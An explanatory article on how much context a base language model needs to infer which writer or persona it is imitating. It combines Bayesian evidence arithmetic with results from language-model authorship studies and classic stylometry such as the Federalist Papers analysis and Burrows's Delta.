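# How much context determines which author or persona a base model imitates

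## What is a base model doing when it imitates a writer?

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. Developers build one by pretraining, which means gathering an enormous body of writing, including books, news articles, computer code and forum threads, and adjusting a neural network until it predicts well how each document continues. If a base model is given the opening of a sermon, it continues the sermon, and if it is given half of an angry product review, it continues in the same angry tone. Nobody labels the opening with its writer, so the model has to match the writer using only the text itself.

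The model reads text as tokens, units that average about three quarters of an English word. The text so far is the model's context, and for any context the model outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Pretraining turns each document into a series of prediction exercises. A sentence of ten tokens yields nine contexts, each paired with the token that followed it. The penalty on each exercise, called the loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true token. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was 0.5, and 4.6 if it was 0.01. To generate text, a program draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the context and runs the model again.

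### Why the writer matters to the prediction

A reporter on the local paper might continue the sentence "The ferry did not run this morning, and" with "officials expect service to resume on Thursday". A commuter on the town forum might continue it with "nobody bothered to tell us, so there goes my shift". Both continuations are good English and fit the facts. The next token depends heavily on which of the two people is writing.

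Real authors write differently enough to measurably affect a language model's loss. In *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-2 models from scratch, each on about 643,000 tokens by one of eight novelists, and measured the loss on a held-out book by each novelist. In all ten repetitions, every author's held-out book had its lowest loss under the model trained on that author. Part of the signal was vocabulary and subject matter, but when the researchers blanked out everything except function words ("the", "of", "but"), the models still learned reliable patterns for five of the eight authors. Each model saw only one author, though, so none had to work out which author it was reading.

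An ordinary base model has to infer a text's source from the text itself, and two experiments with labelled sources suggest that this is part of what pretraining teaches. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) put each document's web address before its text and found that models learned faster. Scrambled addresses also helped, which suggests that the benefit came from grouping documents by source rather than from the words in the address. But training with labels can make models worse at inferring the source from short prompts. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial data with a known hidden source and reports that models trained without labels could infer the source from a short prompt. Models trained with detailed labels did no better than chance on five-token prompts and caught up only on longer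 ones. Models therefore seem to learn to infer the source when nothing else supplies it.

### The prediction as a mixture

Suppose that the ferry sentence could come only from the reporter or the commuter, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. Suppose also that the reporter would write "officials" next with probability 0.10, and the commuter with probability 0.005. (All these numbers are invented.) The best available prediction for "officials" is the average of the two, weighted by how likely each writer is: 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.005 = 0.062. In general,

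P(t | c) = Σ P(w | c) × P(t | c, w)

where t is the next token, c is the context, and the sum runs over every writer w who might have produced the context. "Writer" here means whoever or whatever a text appears to come from, at any level of detail. It could be "a journalist", "a reporter in a ferry town" or one particular person.

Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, write the same formula as an integral over the speaker's hidden states, which include moods and goals as well as identity. They note that sampling from the mixture is equivalent to picking a speaker at random according to the weights and then sampling what that speaker would write. When the context contains little information about the speaker, the weights stay spread over many speakers, so the continuations vary widely.

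Pretraining pushes a model towards this formula because the data come from many writers, and the average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. In the example, if the next token is "officials", the mixture has a loss of 2.78, while a predictor certain that the reporter was writing would have a loss of 2.30. Averaged over all cases, knowing the writer reduces the loss by the mutual information between the writer and the next token, which is never negative. Context that helps identify the writer provides part of that reduction.

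All this describes an ideal predictor. Kang and colleagues derive the formula for the limit of representative data and fully converged training, and a real network only approximates it. The formula constrains the network's outputs, which many different internal mechanisms could produce, so the network need not contain a list of writers.

### Priors, posteriors and nats

The weights in the mixture come from Bayes' rule. Before any context is given, each candidate writer has a prior probability, roughly the share of the training data that such writers produced. The likelihood is the probability that a candidate would have written the context. The posterior is the probability of each writer given the context, and it equals the prior times the likelihood, rescaled so that the probabilities of all candidates sum to one.

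With two candidates it is easier to work in odds. At 0.6 against 0.4, the odds on the reporter are 1.5 to 1. If "officials" appears, a token that the reporter is 20 times as likely to write, the odds become 30 to 1 and the reporter's posterior rises to 0.97. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The log-odds start at 0.41, the new token adds 3.00, and the total is 3.41. The unit, when the logarithms are natural ones, is the nat, and one nat of evidence multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Three possible next tokens have very different effects:

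| Next token | Probability if reporter | Probability if commuter | Evidence for the reporter (nats) | Reporter's posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| officials | 0.10 | 0.005 | +3.00 | 0.97 |
| the | 0.20 | 0.16 | +0.22 | 0.65 |
| nobody | 0.001 | 0.04 | −3.69 | 0.04 |

Contributions from successive tokens add up exactly, provided that each probability is conditioned on all the tokens before it. A common word like "the" barely changes the total, but one distinctive word can be enough to distinguish two candidates.

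The same arithmetic applies to text that the model generates itself. Andreas (2022) points out in *Language Models as Agent Models* that a language model is not initially committed to any particular set of beliefs, and that information about the speaker enters the context gradually, and partly by chance, as the program draws each token. If it happens to draw "officials" after "and", the context then favours the reporter by 30 to 1, and the text that follows will tend to stay in the reporter's voice even though the draw was random.

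### Where the idea comes from

Before the formula was applied to writers, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) used it in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, with a hidden "concept" in place of the writer. One such concept is the pattern that Wikipedia biographies follow. They wanted to explain in-context learning, in which a model's context changes its behaviour without changing its weights. On their account, examples in the context raise the posterior probability of one concept until it dominates the prediction.

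Two works in late 2022 applied this idea to people and characters. *Simulators*, an essay published in September under the name janus, separates the model (the simulator) from the characters and scenes that appear in its output (the simulacra). It compares the model to the laws of physics. The same laws govern a student who passes an exam and one who fails it, so the failure isn't evidence of a flaw in physics. Similarly, a wrong answer from a language model may reflect the character that the prompt set up. The essay is conceptual and offers no measurements. It also concedes that a couple of pages of text leave most of the situation behind them undetermined.

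Three months later, Andreas claimed that language models sometimes infer partial representations of the beliefs and aims of whoever produced the context, and that these representations then cause what the model writes. Andreas tested these claims on a toy encyclopedia with three types of author. One type believed a set of propositions A, another believed a different set B, and the third believed both sets, even where they contradicted each other. A small network trained on 10,000 short articles, each by a single author, without seeing author labels. A simple classifier applied to the network's internal state at the fifth token identified the author type with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for articles by A-type authors, 89% of its output was A-type.

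That result comes from a simplified setting where a writer is only a list of beliefs, and the evidence from full-sized models is less clear-cut. Andreas cites tests on questions that people often get wrong. A prompt attributing the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" raised the share of truthful answers from about 38% to 58%, while a prompt full of conspiracy theories lowered it to under 20%. Neither prompt contained any facts about the questions. However, the Professor Smith prompt explicitly described the professor's aim, and 42% of the answers were still wrong.

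By 2026 researchers were using the idea as a working assumption. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) credit both 2022 works in *The Persona Selection Model* and apply the idea to the AI assistant, which they treat as one of the many characters a model can produce. They also show why "writer" has to be a loose term. They give a base model a short story about Linda, who wants a reference, and David, who secretly wants the same job. A good continuation depends on the aims of Linda, David and the implied narrator.

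*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii et al., 2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. Because these persist, inferring them makes the speaker's text easier to predict. The researchers added their own persona by inserting short first-person comments from an invented speaker with fixed values into about a tenth of the pretraining documents. They describe the underlying claim, that pretraining teaches models to simulate the personas in their data, as a hypothesis.

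### Four abilities that are easy to confuse

People who say that a model "knows who is writing" may mean any of four things, and each needs its own test.

In the weakest case, the model narrows down the kind of writer. Its posterior over authors shifts towards, say, reporters, and its predictions change accordingly. *Truesight*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong for a benchmark of this ability, gives the example of a model inferring from one paragraph that its author is a non-native English speaker who works in finance. The benchmark would score inferring such attributes separately from picking the author out of a list. The proposal reports no results and describes most existing evidence as anecdotal.

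To name the author, a model must also connect the style to a particular name, and for most people who have written anything there is no such connection to learn. A model could predict a stranger's diary very well without being able to name its author. It could also name a famous author correctly because it had memorised the passage, without having learned anything about style.

Experiments also show that predicting a text well is different from correctly identifying its author, at least when the question is whether the model itself wrote the text. *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (2024) reports that the model could predict its own writing much better than human writing, but that this had little bearing on whether it claimed a text as its own. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) found that a larger Llama model denied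 writing well-known passages of Shakespeare that it could predict almost word for word.

A model may also represent the writer internally without stating who it is. The usual evidence is a probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from the model's internal activations, like the one that scored 98% on the toy encyclopedia. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it, so the experiment where Andreas altered the network's starting state matters as much as the probe.

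Producing text that resembles the writer's is a further step. *R$^2$A* (2026) splits the mixture formula at this point into selecting a persona and realising it, and a model can succeed at the first but fail at the second. For example, Kang and colleagues describe how a simulated person with little schooling makes fewer mistakes than a real one would, because models struggle to "unknow" things. A model can also sound like the writer without identifying them, by copying phrases from its context. Success at any one of the four therefore doesn't establish success at the other three.

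### Base models and the models most people use

Most people never use a base model. Companies turn base models into assistants through further training, called post-training, which changes the mixture. According to Kang and colleagues, the personality of a post-trained model's speaker hardly depends on the context any more, because post-training rewards one consistent voice.

Their measurements mostly support this. They compared seven base models, with 7 to 24 billion parameters, to their post-trained versions, having each write the human side of a conversation. The base models predicted human text about as well as their own output, whereas the post-trained versions predicted their own output far better. On a 0-to-1 scale of how closely a set of generated texts matches a set of human ones, the base models scored 0.95 to 0.97 on three collections of online conversation, and the post-trained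 versions scored substantially lower.

In one exchange from a travel-planning task, the simulated traveller had a private list of wishes, and the other party opened by asking how they were. The human traveller and the base model both said they were fine, but the post-trained model immediately said it wanted outdoor seating and precautions against COVID. As an exception to this pattern, post-training did not make the Qwen2.5 models less human-like in a test of how conversational moves follow one another.

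G. reports, however, that post-trained models can recognise their own writing from a sentence or two, while base models cannot. The same paper finds that when a post-trained model reads text by a character very unlike the assistant, its surprise at each token starts high and falls only as evidence builds up that the assistant is not the writer. In the terms used above, post-training has given the assistant a very large prior probability of being the writer.

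Much of the recent evidence about models and writers comes from post-trained models, as does some older evidence. The opening examples in Andreas, which show a model tracking what a physicist and a layperson would each expect to see, came from a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. Such results may not apply to base models. A post-trained model may imitate a writer badly because its assistant voice interferes with an ability that the base model has. It may also be able to name an author when asked partly because it was trained to answer questions.

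## How much evidence should it take to pick out one writer?

Suppose that a text comes from one of 10,000 equally likely writers, and that an ideal reasoner knows exactly how each of them writes. To decide whether a particular writer, w, produced the text, the reasoner compares two hypotheses: either w wrote it, or one of the other 9,999 did. After T tokens, the log-odds in favour of w are

ln [P(w) / (1 − P(w))] + Σ ln [P(xₜ | cₜ, w) / P(xₜ | cₜ, others)]

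where xₜ is the token at position t, cₜ is all the text before it, and "others" is the mixture of the remaining writers. The first term comes from the prior. Each term in the sum is the evidence from one token.

Some tokens count in favour of w and some count against. If w is the true writer, the expected contribution of the next token is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two next-token distributions:

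D = Σ P(x | c, w) × ln [P(x | c, w) / P(x | c, others)]

with the sum running over every possible next token x. D is zero when w and the others would continue the text in the same way, and positive otherwise. To get a sense of scale, imagine someone who puts a comma after 10% of words, while everyone else does so after 5%. That habit is worth 0.10 × ln(0.10/0.05) + 0.90 × ln(0.90/0.95), which is about 0.02 nats per word. Even a twofold difference in a common habit gives very little evidence at any one position.

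### A worked example

With a prior of 1 in 10,000, the log-odds start at −9.2. If each token adds 0.05 nats on average, the log-odds reach zero, or even odds, after 9.2 / 0.05 = 184 tokens, or roughly 140 words. Reaching a posterior of 99%, or odds of 99 to 1, takes another 4.6 nats, for a total of about 276 tokens, or a little over 200 words.

The prior matters less than one might expect, because the evidence needed grows only with the logarithm of the writer's rarity. Making the writer ten times rarer adds 2.3 nats to the evidence needed, or 46 tokens. A writer with a prior of one in a billion would reach even odds after about 415 tokens.

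A single revealing phrase can provide much more evidence than ordinary prose. If w usually signs off with a phrase that w is 1,100 times as likely to write as the others are, the phrase provides 7 nats of evidence, as much as 140 tokens of ordinary prose. The reasoner then needs only about 44 more tokens of ordinary prose to reach even odds.

All these counts are averages, and individual texts vary a lot. When evidence comes in many small pieces, the variance of the total evidence is about twice its mean. After 276 tokens, the log-odds for the true writer would average 4.6 with a standard deviation of about 5.3, so the true writer would still be below even odds in roughly a fifth of texts. It would take about 390 tokens for the true writer to pass even odds in 95% of texts.

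The figure of 0.05 nats per token is only an assumption, and the token counts are inversely proportional to it.

### Measuring the evidence per token

One way to estimate the rate is to train a separate language model on each author and compare the models' losses on a new text. The gap between two models' average losses is the average evidence per token, in nats, for one author over the other. Many papers report perplexity instead, which is e raised to the average loss, so a 7% lower perplexity corresponds to a loss 0.073 nats lower.

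If both models were perfect, the gap on an author's own text would equal the divergence D, but real models give only a rough estimate. A small model trained on a few books misses habits that help distinguish its author, which makes the gap too small. It may also learn the names of recurring characters, which makes the gap larger for reasons that have little to do with style.

Stropkay and colleagues trained a separate GPT-2 model on each of eight novelists. They define the distance between two authors, A and B, as the average of two loss gaps: how much worse A's model does than B's on B's books, and how much worse B's model does than A's on A's books. L. Frank Baum and Ruth Plumly Thompson, who both wrote *Oz* books, are close by this measure, while Jane Austen and Thompson are far apart. The method also assigned the disputed fifteenth *Oz* book to Thompson, in line with the accepted view.

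The paper charts these distances, but its headline result of 100% accuracy is weak evidence about the rate because the test texts were whole books. Over a book of 50,000 tokens, a gap of 0.001 nats per token would add up to 50 nats, far more than enough to choose between eight authors. The models were also tiny. ContextLab, the group behind the study, lists about 8.1 million parameters for the Austen model it released. The gaps also partly reflect the researchers' choice to stop training the models in the paper once the training loss reached 3.0.

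Two studies of personalised models give figures that are easier to convert to nats per token. Liu, Diddee and Ippolito (2024), in *Customizing Large Language Model Generation Style using Parameter-Efficient Finetuning*, adapted the base model Llama-2-7B separately to each of ten authors. Perplexity on held-out books fell by 7.0% on average, or about 0.073 nats per token. The largest fall was 13.6%, or 0.146 nats, for an eighteenth-century writer whose English differs most from the modern text that Llama learned from. These gaps are between the author's model and a general one, which is closer to the "w or someone else" question than a comparison of two novelists. But the general model can adapt to the author as it reads, which may already have narrowed the measured gaps.

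Names account for some of the gap. When Liu and colleagues excluded people's names from the training signal, the perplexity of the P. G. Wodehouse model rose from 9.68 to 10.46. That is an increase of 0.078 nats per token, about as large as the average improvement across authors from the whole adaptation. Wodehouse's books share characters such as Jeeves, so a model that has learned their names can better predict the next book, but this is hardly style. For Austen, the same change added only 0.011 nats.

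The figure is similar for ordinary internet users. In *Examination and Extension of Strategies for Improving Personalized Language Modeling via Interpolation*, Shao, Mantravadi and colleagues (2020) combined a general model with a simple model of each user's word sequences, for 3,265 Reddit users. This lowered perplexity by an average of 5.2%, or about 0.053 nats per word. It did not help about a fifth of users, which is unsurprising given how little some people write. Half of the users in the wider Reddit data posted 20 or fewer comments a year, averaging 13 tokens each.

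Attribution accuracy gives another way to estimate the rate. In *ALMs*, Huang, Murakami and Grieve (2024) fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-2 on the writing of each of 50 candidate authors, then assigned each test text to the author whose model had the lowest perplexity on it. They also shortened the test texts to see how much accuracy fell. On blogs, the method needed 20 tokens to get 60% of texts right and 40 tokens to get 70% right. On news articles, it needed 70 tokens for 60% and 400 for 70%.

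Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, gives the least information that a text must carry for any method to reach a given accuracy. With 50 equally likely authors, 60% accuracy requires at least 1.68 nats and 70% requires at least 2.13. There is also a ceiling, because identifying one author among 50 equally likely ones never takes more than ln 50 = 3.91 nats of information on average. Dividing by the length of the text gives a range for each case:

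| Texts | Tokens | Accuracy among 50 authors | Information about the author (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blogs | 20 | 60% | 0.084 to 0.196 |
| Blogs | 40 | 70% | 0.053 to 0.098 |
| News | 70 | 60% | 0.024 to 0.056 |
| News | 400 | 70% | 0.005 to 0.010 |

The average per token has to fall as texts get longer, because the total can't exceed 3.91 nats. Shorter texts therefore better show how fast evidence arrives at the start, and the assumed 0.05 falls between the lower bounds for 20 tokens of blog and 70 tokens of news. With measured values in the worked example, reaching 99% would take about 190 tokens at 0.073 nats per token and about 580 at 0.024. Those counts are probably too low for 10,000 candidates, since a larger pool contains more people who write alike.

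Subject matter inflates all of these estimates to some degree. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that topical patterns in both collections may have helped their scores. According to *Authorship identification under domain shift* (2023), a survey of methods for attributing texts across topics and genres, separating an author's patterns from general patterns of the language does not automatically remove this dependence. A neural model with one output per author won the English and Greek tasks in a 2015 competition but did poorly on the Dutch task, where the reference and disputed texts came from very different genres.

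### Where in the text the evidence lies

Evidence is also spread unevenly across tokens, which an average rate doesn't show. Huang, Murakami and Grieve (2025), in *Attributing authorship via the perplexity of authorial language models*, measured each token's contribution with the same difference in log-probability that appears in the sum above. In one blog post about a fast-food restaurant coming to town, a single use of the word "towns" was largely responsible for the correct attribution. The blogger used the word in a joke about how people elsewhere behave, and the model for that blogger gave it a much higher probability at that point than the other 49 models did.

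Many other tokens carried almost no information about the author. After "refuses", every model predicted "to". The same word could also be informative in one place and not in another. An "I" at the start of a post was about equally likely for every author, but the probability of later uses in the same post varied considerably between authors.

On average, nouns and other content words carried more information than function words, contrary to a long-standing assumption in stylometry, the statistical study of writing style. The difference was less clear for the novelists Stropkay and colleagues studied. Models given only content words learned reliable patterns for six of the eight authors, and models given only function words did so for five, a difference that was not statistically significant. Models given only parts of speech did so for three. Grammar alone seems to provide relatively little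 evidence, at least for models of that size.

The worked example's steady 0.05 nats per token is therefore a simplification. A real text is more likely to have long stretches with little evidence and a few tokens that each provide a nat or more.

### The cost of not knowing the writer

It may seem that a model which hasn't identified the writer must predict badly. In fact the total cost is small, and the proof takes two lines. Let P(text) be the probability that the mixture gives to the whole text, and let w be the true writer:

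P(text) = Σ P(v) P(text | v) ≥ P(w) P(text | w)

−ln P(text) − [−ln P(text | w)] ≤ ln [1 / P(w)]

The sum in the first line runs over every candidate v, so it is at least as large as the term for w. Taking negative logarithms gives the second line, whose left side is the mixture's total loss minus the total loss of a predictor given the writer's identity from the start. With a prior of 1 in 10,000, this extra loss is at most 9.2 nats in total, however long the text is. Over 1,000 tokens, it averages less than 0.01 nats per token, about 0.3% of a per-token loss of 3.0.

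By Bayes' rule, the extra loss is exactly ln (posterior / prior) for w, with the posterior taken after the whole text. It reaches the full 9.2 nats only if the reasoner becomes certain of w. Suppose w is one of 100 people who write identically. The posterior for w can never rise above 1%, so the extra loss never rises above ln 100 = 4.6 nats. The total loss is lower when the reasoner can't single out w in this way, because all 100 people would continue the text identically and telling them apart would not improve its predictions.

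Training on loss rewards a model for telling writers apart only where their next tokens differ. A model can therefore predict a stranger's diary well without identifying the writer. It may only narrow the candidates to a thousand people with similar habits.

Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of In-Context Learning*, derived a related bound for a learner that must also discover the sources. In their setting, one of N transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, generates each training document. They split the learner's avoidable error into two parts. One part comes from not yet knowing how the sources behave, and it shrinks as the learner sees more documents. The other comes from not knowing which source produced the current document, and after T tokens it averages at most

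ln(N) / T

nats per token. Once pretraining is extensive enough, almost all of the remaining avoidable error is of this second kind. As *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning* (2024) puts the point in a later version of the theorem, only the document's index then has to be deduced. For a million sources and a context of 1,000 tokens, the bound is 0.014 nats per token. With a billion sources it is still only 0.021.

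When the N sources are equally likely, ln(1/P(w)) equals ln N, so the two-line proof gives the same expression. The proof applies to every individual text, but only for a predictor that already has each source's probability distribution over text. The result in Jeon and colleagues is an average over documents and includes the prediction loss from having to learn the sources.

Neither bound gives the number of tokens needed to identify a writer, because that depends on the divergence between writers, which appears in neither formula. The bounds also don't show where in the text the extra loss will occur. If 10,000 people wrote letters that were identical except for the signature, a model would predict the body of each letter as well as possible and then incur the entire 9.2 nats of extra loss at the signature.

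The theory may not describe real models. The main results in Jeon and colleagues assume exact Bayesian inference. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2023), a survey that includes the ln(N)/T bound among Bayesian explanations, cautions that theoretical work in this area relies on simplified models and artificial data. The bounds show what an ideal predictor could achieve, and a trained network may do worse.

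### When the simple sum goes wrong

Multiplying the evidence per token by the number of tokens works only if each token adds new evidence. Suppose half of the candidates use British spelling and half use American. The first "colour" rules out the Americans and doubles the odds on every British writer, which is 0.69 nats of evidence. A later "honour" adds nothing, because all the remaining candidates would spell it that way. Treating ten such spellings as independent would multiply the odds by 1,024 instead of the correct 2.

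The formula at the start of this section avoids the mistake by conditioning each token on everything before it. The analysis in Jeon and colleagues also avoids it, by counting only the information each token adds to the earlier ones. How much a word reveals about the author also depends on the topic. Huang and colleagues give the example of "baseball", which carries very little information about the author in an article on baseball but could be highly distinctive as a metaphor in an article on something else. Even with this correction, the evidence that real models accumulate tends to grow less than proportionally with the length of the context.

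Near-identical writers are also a problem because telling them apart takes so much text. At 0.001 nats per token, going from even odds to 99% between two people takes about 4,600 tokens. A reasoner with many candidates quickly eliminates those who write very differently from w and is always left with those who write similarly. The "others" in the formula therefore match w more and more closely, and the evidence per token falls. In the worked example, if one of the 9,999 others were a near-twin at 0.001 nats per token, the odds between w and the twin would move only from 1 to about 1.3 after 276 tokens.

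The most serious failure occurs when the true writer is not among the candidates. The posteriors must still sum to one, so most of the probability goes to the candidate that fits best, even if the fit is poor. Suppose a stranger wrote the text, and candidate A predicts it 0.30 nats per token worse than the stranger would, while B does 0.35 worse. The log-odds for A over B grow by 0.05 nats per token. After 276 tokens, the odds favour A by about a million to one, although neither candidate wrote the text. Huang and colleagues note that the completeness of the candidate set limits every attribution method.

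A base model will often be in this position, since most people have written little or nothing that appears in its training data. The proof above still limits the model's prediction loss, because it works for any candidate v, whether or not v is the true writer. If v is the best-fitting candidate, the mixture's total loss is at most ln(1/P(v)) above v's. But the mismatch between v and the true writer still adds to the model's loss at every token.

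### Why the type comes before the individual

A reasoner can be sure that a text is by a local reporter long before it can tell which one. This is partly because the posterior for a type of writer is the sum of the posteriors of everyone in it, so it can never be lower than the posterior for any single member. Types also start with a higher prior, and evidence for them usually accumulates faster.

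Divide the 10,000 writers into 20 types of 500 people each. The prior for the correct type is 1 in 20, so its log-odds start at −2.9. Members of a type share a subject, a format and a level of formality, so types should differ more from one another than individuals do within a type. Suppose the text provides 0.10 nats per token about the type and 0.02 about the individual within it (both figures are invented):

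| Question | Starting log-odds | Nats per token | Tokens to even odds | Tokens to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of 20 types? | −2.9 | 0.10 | 29 | 75 |
| Which of 500 people within the type? | −6.2 | 0.02 | 311 | 540 |

The type is nearly certain within a short paragraph, while the individual takes more than a page.

Per-author models show a similar pattern, except that the evidence narrows the choice to a shortlist of authors rather than a type. In the 2025 tests by Huang and colleagues, the correct author ranked first among 50 candidates for 74.9% of news articles and in the top five for 94.0%. For blogs, the figures were 83.6% and 93.0%. A text often had enough evidence to rule out 45 candidates but not to choose between the remaining five.

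The early part of this process usually matters most for prediction. In the example, a predictor given only the type does 0.02 nats per token worse than one given the individual, and the total disadvantage is at most 6.2 nats.

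## How much text have stylometrists needed to attribute authorship?

In 1787 and 1788, 85 essays appeared in New York under the name Publius, urging the state to ratify the new United States Constitution. Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay wrote them, but historians could not agree whether Hamilton or Madison wrote twelve of these *Federalist Papers*. The statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace published an answer in 1964. They measured how often each man used certain common words, converted the counts of those words in each disputed essay into log-odds, and added up the log-odds. The total favoured Madison for all twelve essays.

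"Upon" was one of their most useful words. Hamilton used it about three times per thousand words and Madison hardly ever, say 0.2 times per thousand. If both men scattered the word at random at those rates, a 2,000-word essay with k uses of "upon" would provide

2 × (3 − 0.2) + k × ln(0.2 / 3) ≈ 5.6 − 2.7k

nats of evidence for Madison. The 5.6 is the difference between the number of uses expected from Hamilton, 6, and from Madison, 0.4. An essay with no "upon" at all multiplies the odds on Madison by about 270, while two uses cancel nearly all of that. Real authors bunch their words more than this simple model assumes, so Mosteller and Wallace also used one that allows for bunching, which makes each word count for less.

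They had an easy case in some ways, with two candidates, plenty of known writing by both, and a single genre and subject. Even so, not every method reproduces their results. In an online discussion begun by Evans (2018), *Question on sample size*, the stylometrist David Hoover reported that his tests almost always attribute one disputed essay, No. 55, to Hamilton.

### Why function words?

Most of the words that Mosteller and Wallace counted were function words. Content words can carry more evidence about the writer, as the per-author language models showed, but stylometrists preferred function words for other reasons. The usual one is that writers do not consciously control how often they use them (Luyckx and Daelemans, *The effect of author set size and data size in authorship attribution*, 2011). Function words also occur in nearly every document, and often enough that even a moderately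 long text gives a usable estimate of their rates.

The other traditional reason for using function words, that they do not depend on topic, is only partly true. *Authorship identification under domain shift* describes a study of two Greek journalists who both wrote about culture and politics. Four of ten frequent function words varied significantly with topic. When restricted to 22 measures that did not vary with topic, a classifier could no longer tell culture from politics, but its accuracy at telling the journalists apart fell only from 96% to 93%.

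Members of the Computational Stylistics Group took the sequence of parts of speech in Anne Brontë's *Agnes Grey* and filled each position with a random word with the same part of speech from books by Thackeray. The resulting text was closer to Brontë when compared on a short list of the most frequent words, but closer to Thackeray on a long list. The experiment shows that the frequencies of the most common words largely reflect how an author builds sentences, while longer lists increasingly reflect vocabulary.

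### Burrows's Delta

In 2002 John Burrows published a simpler method, Delta, which became a standard tool for literary attribution. It works as follows:

1. List the most frequent words in the whole collection of texts, perhaps the top 200.
2. For each text, calculate the share of its words that each listed word makes up.
3. Convert each share to a z-score, by subtracting the average share across the collection and dividing by the standard deviation.
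4. Compare the disputed text to each candidate's writing by averaging the absolute differences between their z-scores.
5. Attribute the text to the candidate with the smallest average difference.

For n words, the distance between texts A and B is

Δ(A, B) = (1/n) Σ |zᵢ(A) − zᵢ(B)|

where zᵢ is the z-score of the i-th word. Without the third step, "the" would dominate the result simply because it is so common. Later researchers changed the fourth step. *Improving Burrows' Delta*, a comparison of distance measures on three collections, found that Cosine Delta, which uses the angle between the two lists of z-scores, performed best and was more stable as the word list grew.

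Delta gives a distance rather than the probability that Mosteller and Wallace's method gives, and some candidate is always the nearest. When the stylometrist Maciej Eder tested *The Picture of Dorian Gray* against a collection with no other Oscar Wilde in it, the standard method ranked Thomas Hardy first. Eder then repeated the test with many randomly chosen word lists, and the result was split between John Galsworthy (54%), Hardy (35%) and Charlotte Brontë (11%). Such a split is at least a sign that the true author may be missing.

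Delta needs long texts because word frequencies are noisy in short ones. A word that makes up 1% of an author's writing appears about 10 times in a 1,000-word sample, give or take 3, so the measured frequency is typically off by 0.3 percentage points. In 5,000 words, the typical error is 0.14 points. A hypothetical true difference of about 0.2 points between authors would be smaller than the typical error in the short sample but larger than the error in the long one.

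### How short can a sample be?

Eder tested how much text attribution needs in a 2015 study. According to the Computational Stylistics Group, Eder drew 500 words at random from each of 63 English novels and attributed these samples using Delta with the 200 most frequent words. Eder repeated the process with increasingly long samples, up to 20,000 words. Because every sample came from the same novels, differences between naturally short and long genres could not affect the comparison.

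Accuracy rose steeply with sample length at first, then levelled off at around 5,000 words. With 1,000-word samples, more than 60% of attributions were wrong. German, Polish and Hungarian novels also needed about 5,000 words, according to *Authorship identification under domain shift*, while Latin prose needed about 2,500. Eder also tested continuous passages, the form a real disputed text usually takes, and they gave lower accuracy than random words in every collection.

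The 5,000-word minimum applies to Delta with a vocabulary of 200 words, though it is often quoted for attribution in general. This method ignores word order, phrases, punctuation and the rest of the vocabulary. The per-author GPT-2 models used all of these, and could often pick the right author out of 50 from 20 tokens of a blog. Blogs differ from novels, and subject matter probably helped, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that Delta discards most of the evidence in a text.

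In his next study, *Short Samples in Authorship Attribution* (2017), Eder argued that for methods based on word frequencies, an average over a whole collection hides large differences between texts. He took 100 English novels by 33 authors, removed one novel at a time, and tried to attribute it to its author using the other 99. He drew 100 random samples of each length from each novel, so every novel got its own accuracy curve. He repeated this with several classifiers and word lists of different lengths.

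For many of the novels, including Henry James's *The Ambassadors*, fewer than 2,000 words were enough. For Galsworthy's *Saint's Progress*, accuracy never levelled off, even in very long samples. The method did not attribute Robert Louis Stevenson's *Catriona* correctly at any length. The group concluded that these results partly falsified the 2015 finding, since 1,500 words can be enough for some texts while 20,000 are too few for others.

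*Catriona* shows that longer samples can't correct every misattribution. They reduce random noise, so the measured word shares get closer to the novel's true shares. But if those true shares are closer to another author's than to those in Stevenson's other books, the average evidence per word favors the wrong candidate, and a longer sample makes the wrong answer more stable.

Nobody can check which kind of case an anonymous text is. As a partial remedy, Eder proposes measuring how consistent the answers are across samples, by squaring the proportion of samples assigned to each author and adding up the squares. The score is 1 if all 100 samples go to one author and 0.25 if they split evenly between four. For *Catriona* the answers were inconsistent, which would have given a researcher reason not to trust them, but the score can't reveal an answer that is consistently wrong.

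### More candidates and less reference text

The number of candidates has a large effect on accuracy. Luyckx and Daelemans used essays that 145 Dutch-speaking students wrote about the same documentary, which kept topic, genre and education roughly constant. They split each essay into ten fragments of about 140 words, used nine as reference text and tried to attribute the tenth. The table gives their results using sequences of three characters. The last column gives the lower bound from Fano's inequality, which is not from their paper.

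| Candidates | Accuracy | Accuracy from guessing | Least information (nats per fragment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 80% | 50% | 0.19 |
| 5 | 51% | 20% | 0.24 |
| 10 | 37.6% | 10% | 0.27 |
| 50 | 17.7% | 2% | 0.24 |
| 145 | about 11% | 0.7% | 0.21 |

Accuracy falls sharply as candidates are added, but the lower bound on the information each fragment provides hardly changes. The true amounts could differ more, but the results are consistent with each fragment providing about the same evidence throughout, while the information needed to identify the author rises from 0.69 nats for two candidates to 4.98 for 145. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how distinctive someone's writing is unless the number of candidates is also given.

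Accuracy also depends on the method. In an earlier paper on the same essays, *Authorship Attribution and Verification with Many Authors and Limited Data*, Luyckx and Daelemans (2008) reported 97% accuracy with two candidates and 34% with all 145. Combining several kinds of features raised the latter to almost 50%. *Authorship identification under domain shift* cites a study that still ranked the right blogger first in 20% of cases with 100,000 candidates, given three posts to identify.

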